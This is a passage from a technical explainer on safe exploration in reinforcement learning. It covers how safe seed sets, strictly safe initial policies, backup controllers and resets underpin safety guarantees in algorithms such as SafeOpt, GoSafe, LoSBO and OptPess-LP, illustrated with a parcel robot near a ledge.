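# The safe initial policy and backup controller assumption in safe exploration

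## What a learner must be given before it can explore safely

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error in an unknown environment without violating a safety constraint. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) improves its behaviour using the rewards that follow its actions. Control engineering has a closely related problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent discovers that an action is bad by taking it. This is harmless when the agent is playing a board game, but it can wreck a helicopter, so researchers have looked for algorithms with proofs that they are safe during learning as well as after it.

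Most of these proofs assume that the learner starts with a few actions known to be safe, a whole policy known to be safe, or a trusted controller that can take over when things go wrong. This assumption has several names, including safe initial policy, safe baseline, safe seed and backup controller.

### A robot near a ledge

A wheeled robot carries parcels on a raised loading platform, with its dock at one end and a ledge with a one-metre drop at the other. At each time step the robot is in some state (a position and a speed) and takes an action: speed up, brake or turn. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action, because the floor has unmapped slippery spots. With a reward of one unit per delivered parcel, this is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that selects an action in each state.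 The task is to find a policy with high expected total reward without knowing the transition probabilities beforehand.

A constrained MDP has a cost as well as a reward, and a limit on that cost (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*). Let the cost be 1 for every step that the robot spends on the last half-metre before the ledge or on the ground below, and 0 elsewhere. An episode lasts 100 steps, after which a worker carries the robot back to its dock. The policy's expected total cost per episode must not exceed the limit τ. Setting τ = 1 allows an average of one such step per episode.

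### Three meanings of "safe"

A budget on expected cost is only one way to define safety. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed seven common formulations, and most theorems on exploration use some version of these three:

- **Expected cost within a budget:** E[c(s₁,a₁) + … + c(s_H,a_H)] ≤ τ, where H is the length of the episode.
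- **No bad state, with high probability:** the chance that the robot enters a bad state at any point in the episode is at most some small δ.
- **No bad state ever:** at every step, the cost stays under its threshold with probability 1.

A policy can meet either of the first two and fail the other. Suppose one policy cuts a corner in every episode and spends exactly one step beside the ledge. Its expected cost of 1 meets the budget, but it enters a bad state in every episode. A second policy stays well away from the ledge, except that in one episode out of fifty it skids off at the start and lies on the ground for all 100 steps. Its 2% rate of bad episodes is within a 5% limit, but its expected cost is 100/50 = 2, twice the budget.

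Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that the two formulations are not equivalent, although a suitable choice of cost makes the first imply the second. The link is the union bound, which Wachi and colleagues spell out:

P(at least one bad step) ≤ P(step 1 is bad) + … + P(step H is bad) = E[number of bad steps].

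If each bad step counts as 1 against the budget, a budget of 0.05 therefore keeps the chance of a bad episode at 5% or less. But a policy with a low chance of a bad episode can still exceed the budget. The skidding policy has a failure rate of only 2%, yet it would exceed this budget by a factor of forty.

A learner with only noisy data about its environment can rarely be certain of anything, so theorems that it will "never" violate a constraint usually mean that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no violation occurs at any step of the entire run. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn against confusing this with a guarantee that each step is safe with high probability. If every step carries an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of having none is about 37% after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 10,000.

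The phrase "zero constraint violation", common in work on constrained MDPs, is easy to misread for a related reason. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove zero violation throughout learning. Because their constraint is cumulative, this means that, with high probability, every policy the learner executes has an expected cost within the budget. A learner that always ran the brisk policy would meet this guarantee despite taking one bad step in every episode.

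Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that guarantee safety only after convergence from those that also guarantee it during training. Only the second group explores safely, and its algorithms need something to keep them safe from the start, such as a safe initial policy or a backup controller.

### Heaven or Hell

Even a clever algorithm cannot guarantee safe exploration if it is given nothing beforehand. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an example called "Heaven or Hell". The learner starts with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing it can observe before choosing tells the two apart, and once it has chosen, it cannot go back. On the platform, the actions might be two unlit ramps, one down to the warehouse floor and one over the ledge.

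Marcus Hutter had used the same example in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It has two possible environments. In the first, action 1 earns a reward of 1 at every later step and action 2 earns nothing. In the second, the roles are swapped. A policy tailored to the true environment collects a total reward of T over T steps. Any policy that makes the same choice in both environments collects 0 in one of them.

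Choosing at random does not help the learner. If it takes action 1 with probability p, its expected total reward is pT in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second, and the smaller of these is at most T/2. Regret, the total reward lost compared with a reference policy (here the tailored one), is then at least T/2 in one of the two environments. This loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, and more computing power does not reduce it. Impossibility theorems extend this reasoning to richer settings.

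If the learner also has a third action, staying at the dock for no reward, and is told that this action is safe, the robot can avoid the drop forever by never moving. But then it will never find out which ramp is the good one, and its regret against the tailored policy will be the full T. A safe initial policy is therefore enough to keep the robot safe, but to learn, it also needs another source of information about the places it has not been.

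Several kinds of information break the tie:

- **Smoothness** means that similar states or actions have similar consequences. If the floor's measured safety value at one spot is 5 units above the limit, and the value cannot fall by more than 2 units per metre, every spot within 2.5 metres is safe before a wheel touches it. Roderick and colleagues use a looser kind of similarity, which they illustrate with a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. Smoothness only carries knowledge from one place to another, however, so it needs at least one place where something is already known.
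- **A model** lets the learner compute where each ramp ends. A partial model helps as well: Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the learner knows exactly how its actions move it around and does not know which places are dangerous.
- **A safe start** settles the matter directly if someone has already marked one of the ramps as safe.
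- **A helper**, or mentor, points to the right ramp when asked.

Plaut and colleagues add another way around the problem, which is to assume that every error is recoverable. They describe this as the most common approach in learning theory. The learner still knows no more about the two ramps, but it can now leave Hell, so a wrong choice loses only a limited amount of reward.

### Four forms of the assumption

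A **safe seed set** is a set of actions, parameters or states known to be safe before learning starts. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent begins in a safe location. To keep the learner safe beyond one step, Roderick and colleagues require a closed set, in which every possible next state also offers an action from the set. They also require that the learner can travel between any two states in the set without leaving it. In the setting of Turchetta and colleagues, a single state is enough if it has an action leading back to itself, as when a robot can stay parked at its dock.

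**A strictly safe policy** has an expected cost below the budget rather than equal to it. If crawling along the centre of the platform costs 0.2 per episode on average and the budget τ is 1, the safety margin τ − c⁰ is 0.8. A learner can use this margin to try things whose cost it knows only roughly. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) assume that the learner knows both the policy and its cost. They call knowledge of a safe policy necessary because the constraint has to hold in every episode, including the first.

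*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) distinguishes the existence of a strictly safe policy (the Slater condition) from the learner's knowledge of one. Existence alone does not ensure safety during learning. A learner given neither the policy nor its cost has to find both by experiment, and the guarantee weakens from zero violation to a total violation that stays below a constant. The regret bound for the zero-violation algorithm, OptPess-LP, also depends on the safety margin τ − c⁰, the gap between the cost limit and the safe policy's cost. Its leading term is proportional to 1/(τ − c⁰), so halving the margin doubles that term.

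Knowing a safe policy is different from knowing a list of safe actions. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) constructs a small MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in what they do afterward. Similarly, under a budget of 1, an agent may take one step per episode on the strip beside the ledge but not ten, so the strip itself cannot be labeled as allowed or forbidden.

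**A backup controller** is a trusted controller that takes over from the learner and brings the system to a set where it can stay safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines it using an invariant set and the recoverable states around that set. Once inside the invariant set, the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. From a recoverable state, the backup controller brings the system to the invariant set within a fixed time without breaking the constraint on the way.

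For the robot, the invariant set might be every stationary position on the safe part of the platform, and the backup controller might simply brake. A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a, which is 1 metre at 1 metre per second and 0.5 metres per second squared. The state is therefore recoverable if the forbidden strip begins 1.2 metres ahead, but if it begins 0.8 metres ahead, a violation is already inevitable even though the cost so far is zero. Roderick and colleagues call this delayed danger and give the example of a tightrope walker who has lost balance but not yet fallen. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) draws the same distinction between a safe set, where the constraint holds now, and a feasible set, where it will keep holding under the current policy.

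**The ability to return or reset** lets a learner get back to states it has left. In this literature, an MDP is called ergodic if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and they point out that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly cannot recover on its own after a crash. They therefore restrict the learner to exploration policies from which it could still get home, with at least a chosen probability, if someone recalled it at a random moment. With a reset, something outside the learner returns it, like the worker who carries the robot to its dock.

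| Form | What it supplies for the first move | What it supplies for later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seed set | An action already certified as safe | Known points from which to extend confidence bounds to neighbours |
| Strictly safe policy | A policy to run in the first episode | A fallback for any later episode, and a margin to absorb estimation error |
| Backup controller with invariant set | A test: move only if the next state is recoverable | A certified path to safety from every recoverable state |
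| Return or reset | Nothing by itself | A route to familiar ground, so that one error does not spoil the whole run |

### A first move and a way out

A safety proof generally needs the items in both right-hand columns because they play different roles in an induction over time. The first move provides the base case, and the way out provides the inductive step, which ensures that after each action the learner has another safe one available.

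A learner can be safe but stuck, like a robot that takes a ramp down to a safe platform with no way back up. Roderick and colleagues call such places "safe islands". Turchetta and colleagues rule them out by imposing three conditions on every state the learner visits: it must satisfy the safety constraint, the learner must be able to reach it from states already known to be safe, and the learner must be able to get back from it through safe states (returnability). Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a skier who avoids a slope for the same reason, because it leads into a valley without a lift.

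Resets have the opposite gap. The worker can pick the robot up after a fall, but this doesn't repair its cracked casing or undo the harm to a person it landed on. Resets and ergodicity are therefore good assumptions for bounding regret but poor ones for bounding violations, unless the return route must also be safe.

A backup controller can both provide a way back to safety and determine which moves the learner is allowed to make, provided the robot starts in a recoverable state. In model predictive shielding, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues review, a monitor simulates the learner's policy for one control interval and then the backup controller from the resulting state. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the invariant set, the learner keeps control for that interval; otherwise the backup controller acts. This would not protect a robot switched on at full speed 0.8 metres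 from the strip, because even good brakes could not stop it in time.

With a strictly safe policy, the way out is the reset between episodes, which is easy to overlook because it is part of the problem definition. In the theorems for constrained MDPs discussed above, every episode starts from the same initial state or distribution of states. Plaut and colleagues therefore describe this work as assuming both a safe policy and periodic resets. Without the worker in the example, a robot that ended one episode on the ground would begin the next one there.

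The result of Mestres and colleagues isolates what the initial policy contributes. Their algorithm adjusts a policy's parameters step by step, and they bound the excess over the safety limit after t updates, V(t), by

V(t) ≤ Π(t)·V(0) + (1 − Π(t))·c̄,

where Π(t) shrinks towards zero if the step size is constant, and c̄ is an error term that depends on the quality of the estimates. The bound holds with high probability, under conditions on smoothness and step size and provided that each update has a feasible solution. A safe initial policy has V(0) ≤ 0, so the excess never rises above c̄. An unsafe one is not fatal to the theorem, because its excess decays. Suppose that the limit on falls is 5% of episodes, the first policy falls in 35%, and each update multiplies Π by 0.9. The initial excess of 30 percentage points contributes at most 3.6 after twenty updates. But each update needs a fresh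 batch of episodes to estimate from, and in the first batch about one episode in three ends at the foot of the ledge. Mestres and colleagues trained in simulation before moving their policies to a humanoid robot and a small drone, so falls during training broke no hardware. A robot that has to learn on the platform itself needs V(0) ≤ 0 from the start.

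## Safe seed sets and how far they can grow

A learner must start with at least one action known to be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from such a seed and finds more safe actions. Each action is a setting to test, such as a medical treatment, a film recommendation or a controller's parameters. SafeOpt tests one setting at a time. Each test returns a noisy score, and the true score of every tested setting must be at least h, the safety threshold. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), for example, the seed was the parameters of an initial safe controller. One test does not affect the conditions of the next so, unlike in an MDP, the learner does not have to make sure it can return from the states it visits.

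### Growth from a single point

Suppose the parcel robot has one dial, which sets its steering gain. A trial run at setting x gets a score f(x), and a score below 0 means the robot came too close to the ledge. The seed is setting 0, which scores 2. Suppose also that, like the safety value of the platform floor, the score can change by at most a fixed amount L, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of the dial. Every setting within 2/L of the seed is then known to be safe. This radius is 2 if L = 1 but only 0.5 if L = 4.

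The learner can now test the edge of the certified range and extend it. Suppose the true curve, unknown to the learner, falls by half a point per unit of the dial and crosses zero at setting 4. With exact scores and L = 1, successive tests move the edge to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and six tests bring it within 0.1 of the boundary. With L = 4, the edge moves to 0.5, 0.94, 1.32 and 1.66, and it takes 28 tests to get equally close. Both constants are valid for this stretch of the curve, but the more cautious one makes learning much slower.

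Real scores are noisy, so SafeOpt uses confidence intervals from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel, k(x, x′), specifies how strongly the scores at two settings are related. After each test, the process gives every setting a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near tested settings and large far from them. The confidence interval is μ(x) ± √β·σ(x). SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the lower bound ℓ(x) never falls and the upper bound u(x) never rises. The factor β must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true curve stays inside the intervals at all settings and in all rounds.

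Each round then has four steps:

1. **Update the safe set.** A setting x′ joins if some x already in the set has ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
2. **Find the candidate maximisers.** These are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set, so that they could still turn out to be the best.
3. **Find the expanders.** These are the safe settings that would certify at least one new setting if their true score equalled their upper bound, meaning u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set.
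4. **Test the most uncertain setting** among the maximisers and expanders, the one with the widest interval.

Suppose L = 1, the safe set reaches setting 1.9, and the intervals are [1.9, 2.1] at setting 0, [0.9, 1.7] at setting 1 and [0, 1.8] at setting 1.9. Of these three, only setting 0 can still be the best. But SafeOpt tests setting 1.9, because it has the widest interval and a score of 1.8 there would extend the safe set to 3.7. A greedier rule, which tests the safe setting with the highest upper bound, would stay at 0. Sui and colleagues tried that rule on 100 random functions with 100 random seeds each. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it didn't test low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe region, and on average SafeOpt found better settings.

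### The reachable set

How well SafeOpt can do depends on where it starts. Suppose that testing can pin down a score only to within ε. Sui and colleagues define a one-step reachability operator, which adds to a set S every setting that S could certify at that accuracy:

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

Applying the operator repeatedly to the seed S₀ gives the reachable safe set, R̄_ε(S₀). The benchmark for SafeOpt is the best score in this set, because a learner that has accuracy ε and can extrapolate only with the Lipschitz constant cannot certify any point outside it as safe.

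For the robot's dial with ε = 0.2, the reachable set ends at 3.6, where the true score is 0.2. SafeOpt works on a finite list of settings, which makes the reachable set smaller. If the settings are 0.1 apart, growth ends at 3.5 with L = 1 and at 2.9 with L = 4. Setting the Lipschitz constant too high can therefore shrink the final safe set as well as slow its growth.

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tested setting is safe and, after a finite number of tests, SafeOpt's recommendation scores within ε of the best in the reachable set. The bound on the number of tests grows with the size of the reachable set and with 1/ε². The theorem assumes a non-empty seed set, a valid Lipschitz constant and a bound on the function's norm, which measures its size and roughness.

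Sui and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on recorded data. In one test it recommended films to a user, starting from a seed of *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. Its first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, the mean of all ratings. GP-UCB, a standard algorithm with no safety rule, made an unsafe recommendation on its fourth try. The other data set contained muscle responses to 126 configurations of spinal stimulation in injured rats. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set, while GP-UCB soon chose configurations below the threshold.

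### Why a gap stops the growth

Suppose the robot's score curve continues past setting 4, falls to −0.5 at setting 5, rises back through zero at 5.5 and peaks at 4 at setting 9.5. SafeOpt will never try setting 9.5, even though it is safe and its score is the highest on the dial, twice the seed's.

To see why, take any x on the near side of the gap, any x′ on the far side, and a setting z between them with f(z) < 0. The Lipschitz condition gives

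f(x) ≤ f(z) + L·|x − z| < L·|x − x′|,

so f(x) − L·|x − x′| is below zero and x cannot certify x′. More data does not help, because the inequality holds for the true scores. SafeOpt could cross the gap only if L were too small, and then its certificates would be worthless.

Sui and colleagues' random-function experiment shows the same limit. They measured regret against the best reachable score. GP-UCB's regret was negative because it ignored the threshold and found better settings that SafeOpt could not reach.

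### Crossing the gap with a backup policy

SafeOpt treats a trial as a black box: it chooses a setting and waits for the score. A robot's operator can do more, because a robot takes time to reach the ledge and someone can stop it on the way. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, used this to search beyond the gap. They still assume a safe seed, but their algorithm learns its own backup policies from it, in three stages:

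- **Local search.** GoSafe runs SafeOpt over the controller settings from the normal starting state.
- **Mapping the backups.** It varies the starting state as well, and learns which settings keep the system safe from which states.
- **Global search.** It tries settings that may be unsafe, but only from states for which it has a backup. If the state reaches the edge of the mapped safe region, GoSafe switches to a setting known to be safe from there. If the trial ends without a switch, the new setting joins the safe set and local search starts again around it.

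On the platform, the robot could try setting 9.5 this way, with a trusted setting ready to take over. GoSafe keeps SafeOpt's guarantee that all trials are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same probability, it also finds a near-optimal setting if the system's path under the best setting never touches the edge of the largest safe region GoSafe can learn. If the best setting takes the system outside that region, GoSafe will interrupt the trial every time.

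Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor-driven rotating arm keeps upright. The algorithm tuned two feedback gains. After 20 rounds of local search and 100 rounds of mapping, it began the global search, where most trials ended early with a switch to the backup. It eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than any in the first, and the pole never dropped. Expected improvement with constraints, a method that allows failures during the search, found a similar controller in 28 rounds with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 rounds with 7 failures in another.

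The mapping stage scales poorly because it explores combinations of settings and states on a grid. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) report in *GoSafeOpt* that more than three state dimensions are already a challenge. Their algorithm gets its backups as a by-product of local search. If a run with setting *a* was safe from start to finish, *a* is a valid backup for every state along that run, however the system arrives there, because the future depends only on the current state.

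During a global trial, GoSafeOpt compares the current state x with the stored pairs of a setting a and a state x_s. It lets the trial continue only if some pair satisfies

ℓ(a) ≥ L_x·(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ),

where ℓ(a) is the lower bound on the safety value of that setting, L_x is a Lipschitz constant for the state and Ξ is the furthest the system can move between two measurements. With ℓ(a) = 0.5, L_x = 1 and Ξ = 0.1, the robot may stray up to 0.4 from the stored state before the backup takes over.

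This works only for constraints on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. It fails for a budget on total cost, because the costs before and after the switch can each be within the budget while their sum exceeds it.

Sukhija and colleagues simulated a robot arm with seven joints and a six-dimensional state, in 20 runs of 200 trials. In a reaching task with two safe regions, SafeOpt barely improved on its initial policy, while GoSafeOpt found the second region and came within 0.007 of the best value from an exhaustive grid search. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. GoSafeOpt's failures occurred during local search, and Sukhija and colleagues expect SafeOpt to have similar failures if it started in the other region. In a path-following task, both methods were safe throughout and GoSafeOpt again performed better.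 A third method, expected improvement with constraints, did about as well as GoSafeOpt on that task but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials. Sukhija and colleagues also report that GoSafeOpt performed better than SafeOpt on the physical arm.

Neither method helps when nobody can interrupt a trial. For example, a doctor cannot withdraw an injection after giving it, so exploration still cannot cross a gap between safe doses.

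### How large a seed must be

Knowing more about the shape of the constraint is another way to cross a gap. If the safety value is a linear function of the action, a few measurements determine it everywhere, including on the far side of an unsafe region, whereas a Lipschitz constant gives useful bounds only near tested points.

In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) place a condition on the seed. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, first takes random actions from the seed for a fixed number of rounds. It then certifies as safe any action whose lower confidence bound is above the threshold, wherever it lies, and chooses the most promising one. If the seed meets the condition and the first phase is long enough, the certified set contains, with high probability, the best of the actions that clear the threshold by at least ε. Regret against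 this action then grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

The seed has to contain enough variety. Suppose the safety value in two dimensions is θ·x, with θ unknown. Seed actions that all lie along one line determine only the component of θ along that line, so the seed needs two actions in different directions. More generally, the kernel corresponds to a list of features of each action, and the seed is varied enough if it contains as many actions with linearly independent features as the list has entries. The squared-exponential kernel, a standard choice for smooth functions, has an infinite list, so Amani and colleagues approximate it with a finite one. The required number of actions is then of order (d + log(T/ε))^d, where d is the dimension of the action. The last row of the table sets the unknown constant in this expression to 1, with T = 500 and ε = 0.01.

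| Form of the constraint | Seed actions for d = 2 | Seed actions for d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 5 |
| Quadratic | 6 | 21 |
| Cubic | 10 | 56 |
| Squared-exponential kernel | about 160 | about 1 million |

For constraints of unknown shape, the condition thus requires a seed that few practitioners could supply. But the condition is only sufficient, so smaller seeds may work. In simulations with a squared-exponential kernel, Amani and colleagues gave the learner only 100 two-dimensional actions in total. SGP-UCB did poorly with a small seed. With a medium seed, StageOpt, a version of SafeOpt that expands the safe set before optimising, performed well by comparison. With a large seed, SGP-UCB beat both StageOpt and a SafeOpt variant, because the reachable sets of those two methods did not contain the best action.

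Some seeds are useless however long the learner experiments. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove this for a learner that knows only that the constraint belongs to some class of functions F. Suppose that a set P of safe actions contains the seed and has two properties:

- **Nothing further can be certified.** Even if the learner knew the constraint exactly on P, every action outside P would be unsafe under some function in F that agrees with this knowledge.
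- **P is not good enough.** Its best action is worse than the best safe action overall by at least c > 0.

Then any algorithm that guarantees safety in every round has a regret of at least c·T. It must be safe for every function in F, so it can never leave P and loses at least c each round. With c = 0.1, it loses at least 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

The theorem applies to the dial. The settings from 0 to 4 form such a set, because a curve that keeps falling after 4 would fit every measurement the learner could take at those settings. The best score in the set is 2 and the best score at any safe setting is 4, so a learner that must guarantee safety loses at least 2 points in each round.

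In Sridharan and Yoo's example, the constraint is linear and the seed contains only the zero action. Every linear function is 0 there, so playing the zero action reveals nothing and the learner must play it forever. If the seed is instead a ball of radius b around zero, their algorithm has a regret bound of order (d/b)·√T, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the radius doubles this bound, but the average regret per round still shrinks towards zero for any positive radius.

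Sridharan and Yoo also prove a kind of converse. Their upper bound on regret contains a term for the conflict between earning reward and learning about the constraint. If, no matter how the learner chooses among certified actions, the average of this term does not vanish as T grows, then no safe algorithm can make its average regret vanish. The difficulty comes from requiring safety in every round. If the total violation only has to grow more slowly than T, the learner can try actions that might be safe but are not certified, and it no longer depends on the seed in this way.

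### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

Even with a good seed, the learner can act unsafely if its confidence intervals are too narrow. Their width depends on B, an upper bound on the unknown function's norm in the kernel's function space (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). A tall or rapidly wiggling curve has a large norm. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that implementations of SafeOpt do not compute valid intervals, and that users have no reliable way to find B.

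The original formula is β = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ), where t is the number of rounds, γ measures how much t rounds of testing can reveal about the function, and B here bounds the square of the norm. With γ = 1, t = 10 and δ = 0.01, the interval extends more than 300 standard deviations to each side of the mean, so the learner could hardly certify anything. Implementations therefore use a small constant instead, typically 2, 3 or 4. The pendulum experiment with GoSafe used 3, so the theorem does not cover its clean record, which is evidence about that pendulum.

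To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The versions with a stated norm bound used a newer, much tighter formula for the intervals, with δ = 0.01. The last column shows how far the final recommendation's score was above the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible.

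| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
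| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, with δ allowing violations in at most 1% of runs. When the norm bound was too low, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function broke the constraint, although the average violation rate across functions was only 0.859%. A user has only one function and cannot tell beforehand whether its violation rate will be high.

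Overestimating the norm is safe but can prevent exploration. When the estimate was twice the true value, the learner failed to start exploring in more than two thirds of the runs. The seed was the same as before, but the intervals were too wide for the learner to certify any neighbours. The required seed size therefore depends on how much the learner knows about the function.

As a remedy, Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which removes the norm from the safety rule. If a test at x returns y, the noise is never larger than E, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then f(x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′). LoSBO certifies x′ as safe when the right-hand side is at least the threshold h. With y = 2, E = 0.2, L = 1 and h = 0, it certifies every setting within a distance of 1.8 from x. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe setting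 to test next, so a poor model can waste tests but cannot cause a violation. If the bounds E and L are correct, the safety guarantee holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ.

In exchange, the user has to know L and E. Engineers can often relate these to physical quantities, which is the main argument for LoSBO. However, the experiments favoured LoSBO because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%. A user doesn't have the true function, and estimating L from tests would require tests that are already safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore the whole reachable set, although it performed best in these experiments.

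Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm but estimate it from data. In every round their algorithm generates random functions that fit the scores so far, computes their norms and takes a value near the top of the list as B. A neural network can raise this estimate as an extra precaution, but the proof does not rely on it. The number of random functions m has to satisfy

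(1 − γ)^(m−1)·(1 + γ(m − 1)) ≤ κ,

where γ is now the allowed probability that the estimate is too low and 1 − κ is the confidence in that statement. For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, 64 functions are enough. With confidence 1 − κ, the whole run is then safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ).

The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution, so the true function has to be typical of those the algorithm generates. This assumption is easier to work with than a guessed value of B, but it is no easier to check, and an unusually rough function could still have a norm above the estimate. A Lipschitz constant has a plainer physical meaning, so LoSBO is the better choice when an engineer can justify a value for it.

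Both approaches still need a seed. The safety theorem of Tokmak and colleagues assumes a non-empty starting set of settings with scores above the threshold, and LoSBO's proof uses the same assumption as the base case of its induction. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that knowing such a set is the most common requirement in the field.

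## Starting from a known safe policy in a constrained MDP

SafeOpt certifies one setting at a time, but in a constrained MDP the learner has to certify a whole policy, whose cost depends on the states its actions lead to over an entire episode. The algorithms in this section start from a policy known to be safe and use its safety margin to try others.

### When to leave the known policy

OptPess-LP, the algorithm from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, works with a finite number of states S and actions A. It receives the budget τ, a strictly safe policy π⁰ and that policy's cost c⁰, but must learn the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from experience.

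For each step of the episode, the learner counts how often it has taken action a in state s. After N visits, its uncertainty about that pair is β = √(Z/N), where Z is a logarithmic factor. It then adjusts its estimates in two ways:

- **Pessimistic costs.** It adds (1 + HS)·β to the estimated cost, where H is the length of the episode. One β covers the error in the cost itself. The rest covers the transition probabilities, because each of the S probabilities may be off by β and arriving in the wrong state can add at most H to the total cost.
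- **Optimistic rewards.** It adds an even larger multiple of β to the estimated reward, so that unfamiliar actions look attractive.

A policy's pessimistic cost is its expected total cost under these adjusted estimates. With high probability, it is never below the true cost. Before each episode, the learner applies this rule:

1. If the pessimistic cost of π⁰ is (τ + c⁰)/2 or more, run π⁰.
2. Otherwise, take all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ and run the one with the highest optimistic reward, which a linear program can find.

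For the parcel robot, whose crawling policy has a cost of 0.2 against a budget of 1, the threshold is 0.6. The robot crawls until it has learned its usual route well enough for the pessimistic cost to fall below 0.6. It may then add a detour over unfamiliar floor if the pessimistic cost of the whole episode stays within 1. The second step always has at least one eligible policy, because crawling itself qualifies.

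The wait can be impractically long. Suppose the robot has 50 states, 3 actions and 100 steps per episode, and δ = 0.01. To bring the pessimistic cost of crawling down to 0.6, the adjustments must add no more than 0.4 over the episode, or 0.004 per step. Since β is multiplied by 5,001, this takes about 80 trillion episodes, even if the robot follows the same path every time. A practitioner would use a much smaller multiplier and give up the theorem's guarantee, as most users of SafeOpt do.

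### How the margin affects regret

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner runs is within the budget and the regret over K episodes is at most of order

H³/(τ − c⁰)·√(S³AK) + H⁵S³A / min{(τ − c⁰)², τ − c⁰},

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term dominates in long runs, and the second does not depend on K.

A small margin is expensive because the best safe policy may use the whole budget. If uncertainty adds e to its estimated cost, the learner cannot certify it. But the learner can flip a biased coin at the start of each episode, and run π⁰ with probability λ and the better policy otherwise. When the pessimistic cost of π⁰ is at the switching threshold, this mixture fits the budget if

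λ ≥ e / (e + (τ − c⁰)/2).

With a smaller margin, the learner has to fall back on π⁰ more often to offset the same uncertainty. The table shows this for e = 0.1 and a budget of 6, with known policies whose costs are 1, 5 and 5.9. The last three columns are relative to the first row, and the final column uses only the leading term of the bound.

| Safety margin | Episodes spent on π⁰ in the mixture | Leading regret term | Term independent of K | Episodes needed for the same average regret |
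|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 17% | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 50 | 500 | 2,500 |

A policy that barely meets the budget is safe but of little use for learning. Whoever supplies the policy faces a trade-off, because cautious policies leave a large margin below the budget but often earn little reward.

### Optimism about the model

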